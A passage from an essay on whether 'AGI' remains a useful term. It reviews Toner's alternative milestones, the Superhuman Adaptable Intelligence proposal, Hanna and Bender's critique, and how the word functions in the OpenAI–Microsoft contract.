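Toner also explains why the cloud is so wide. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. Real systems are very uneven, so years may pass between the first definition they meet and the last. She suggests that the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most respects.

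Toner thinks people use "AGI" for two main purposes and proposes a replacement for each. Those who mean that AI still has a long way to go can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence". Those who mean that the world will change at some point should name the milestone that will change it. She gives four examples:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to very rapid progress.
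- AI that is as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses on a large scale.
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

Each of these is more informative than "AGI" because it is tied to a specific concern. Someone worried about jobs, for example, needs to know about adaptability and can ignore consciousness. But some of them avoid the old disputes much more than others.

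Self-sufficiency is the clearest alternative, although nobody could safely test it by leaving an AI to run a power grid without people. Applying "fully automates" requires deciding whether a laboratory counts if people still choose the research questions or approve the spending. "As adaptable as people" is a learning-based definition of AGI, so it raises the same questions about which people, which tasks, and whether to measure adaptability in attempts, hours or dollars. Consciousness is harder to measure than AGI, because people can agree on how to score a maths test but not on how to test for consciousness. Toner admits that "superintelligence" is another cloud and says it works for now because it is still far away, so by her own argument people should expect to have to give it up too.

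### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace both the word "AGI" and the goal it names. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already do tasks or be able to learn them, and by whether it must handle all tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important ones in either set. They require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and testable, and conclude that the popular ones all fail. Testing the charter's definition, for instance, would require an endless list of work tasks.

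Much of their case depends on the claim that people don't have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary chess program can beat him easily. They argue that he only seems good at chess because other people are so bad at it. People are good at what evolution needed them to do, such as walking and seeing, and mistake this for generality because they can't perceive the abilities they lack. If so, it is contradictory to define general intelligence as human intelligence.

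Demis Hassabis and Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The reply is correct but doesn't show that the definitions are inconsistent. Something can be called general without covering everything, just as a general store doesn't stock every product. Goertzel and Chollet both say that generality has limits. The chess example can also support the opposite conclusion, because Carlsen learned chess with a brain that didn't evolve for it, whereas programmers built the early chess programs only to play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt very well within their range, which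 is most of what calling them general means under a learning-based definition.

Their objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, that no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment, is also weaker than it looks, because the formula is a scale with no pass mark. It can be useful even if no system ever reaches the top.

Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This learning-based definition sets a higher standard than most because it requires a system to surpass people after adapting. Its main advantage is that a system doesn't need to have every skill at once. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones because tasks compete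 for a network's capacity, as the Atari experiments with IMPALA showed, and they say that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

SAI resolves less than its name suggests because it relies on speed, which is hard to measure. Speed needs a unit, as ARC Prize's comparison of Astra with people showed, and it depends on what a system already knew. Chollet's formula is at least meant to subtract this prior knowledge. With a simple measure of speed, a developer could raise a system's score by training it on thousands of similar tasks in advance.

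Combining learning speeds on different tasks raises the old problem of how to weigh strengths against gaps. Suppose one system learns three new tasks in 10, 10 and 1,000 hours, and another takes 100 hours for each. The first is ten times as fast by the median (10 hours against 100) but less than a third as fast by the mean (340 hours against 100).

The word "useful" is just as open to interpretation. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined utility, mention economic value and social agreement as options, and leave the choice to others. Anyone who chooses economic value will have to answer much the same questions as a reader of OpenAI's charter. Goldfeder and colleagues also say, correctly, that testing skills one by one would never end because there are too many. But a tester could use a random sample of new tasks to estimate how fast a system learns, and could equally well use a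 random sample of jobs to estimate how much work it can do. Sampling would therefore solve this problem for the charter's definition as well as for SAI.

Applied to Astra, SAI gives the same verdict as ARC Prize's definition of AGI: not shown.

### Does the term serve its promoters?

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a more political objection. They argue that the term is vague because vagueness is useful to the people who promote it. In their view, "AGI" suggests something immensely powerful, as "AI" did before marketers overused it, and so attracts private and public money for a technology that nobody has described. Politicians and executives can then promise that AGI will cure diseases or solve climate change, and put less effort into things that would help now. They also say that such promises helped to motivate the ten-year ban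 on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

The history of the Microsoft contract supports part of this. A definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits can't have come from a theory of intelligence, and it matched what investors expected to receive. But the word also worked against the people selling AI. The 2019 clause limited what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology, and Musk used it to attack both companies.

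Part of Hanna and Bender's argument is out of date. They described chatbots as good only at predicting words and treated autonomous science as an empty promise. Since then, an OpenAI model has found a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and models trained to predict words have learned to play games they had never seen. But their point about social problems doesn't depend on what models can do, because homelessness may continue for reasons that no amount of machine intelligence would remove.

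A new word wouldn't fix the problem Hanna and Bender describe, because promoters would use that one instead. They quote the investor Masayoshi Son, who announced in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and then immediately named artificial superintelligence as the real goal. Their advice to ask what problem a speaker is trying to cover up applies to either term.

### The case for keeping the word

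The simplest argument for keeping "AGI" is that vague words can still be useful, as Toner accepts for words like love and justice. People need a way to refer to all the developments that might follow from machines that can do or learn most things, and a list of specific milestones can't include the ones nobody has thought of yet. If a regulator had listed the dangerous abilities it could imagine in 2019, it would probably have left out some that matter now.

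Replacement terms also tend to multiply without resolving the confusion. Toner jokes that after ChatGPT people kept "AGI" and added "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is "obviously a totally different thing". HLMI was carefully defined at first but now has at least two meanings. A new technical term can look more exact than it is, whereas people who read about AGI at least have reason to ask what the writer means.

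These are good reasons to keep using the word in conversation, in conference names and as a rough description of what a laboratory is trying to build, but a contract that uses it needs a test both sides can apply. A contract can instead specify a date or a sum of money, a forecast can specify a benchmark and a score, and a law can specify an amount of computation and give a regulator the power to correct it. Each of these conditions can miss what people care about, but the people involved can tell when it has been met.

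Dropping the word would have one drawback. In 2019 OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial licence, but since October 2025 the licence has also covered models built after AGI is reached. The change made the contract clearer, but it removed a limit on how a company could profit from the technology. OpenAI's charter still says that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and it would be much harder to hold the company to that promise if everyone agreed that the term was meaningless.
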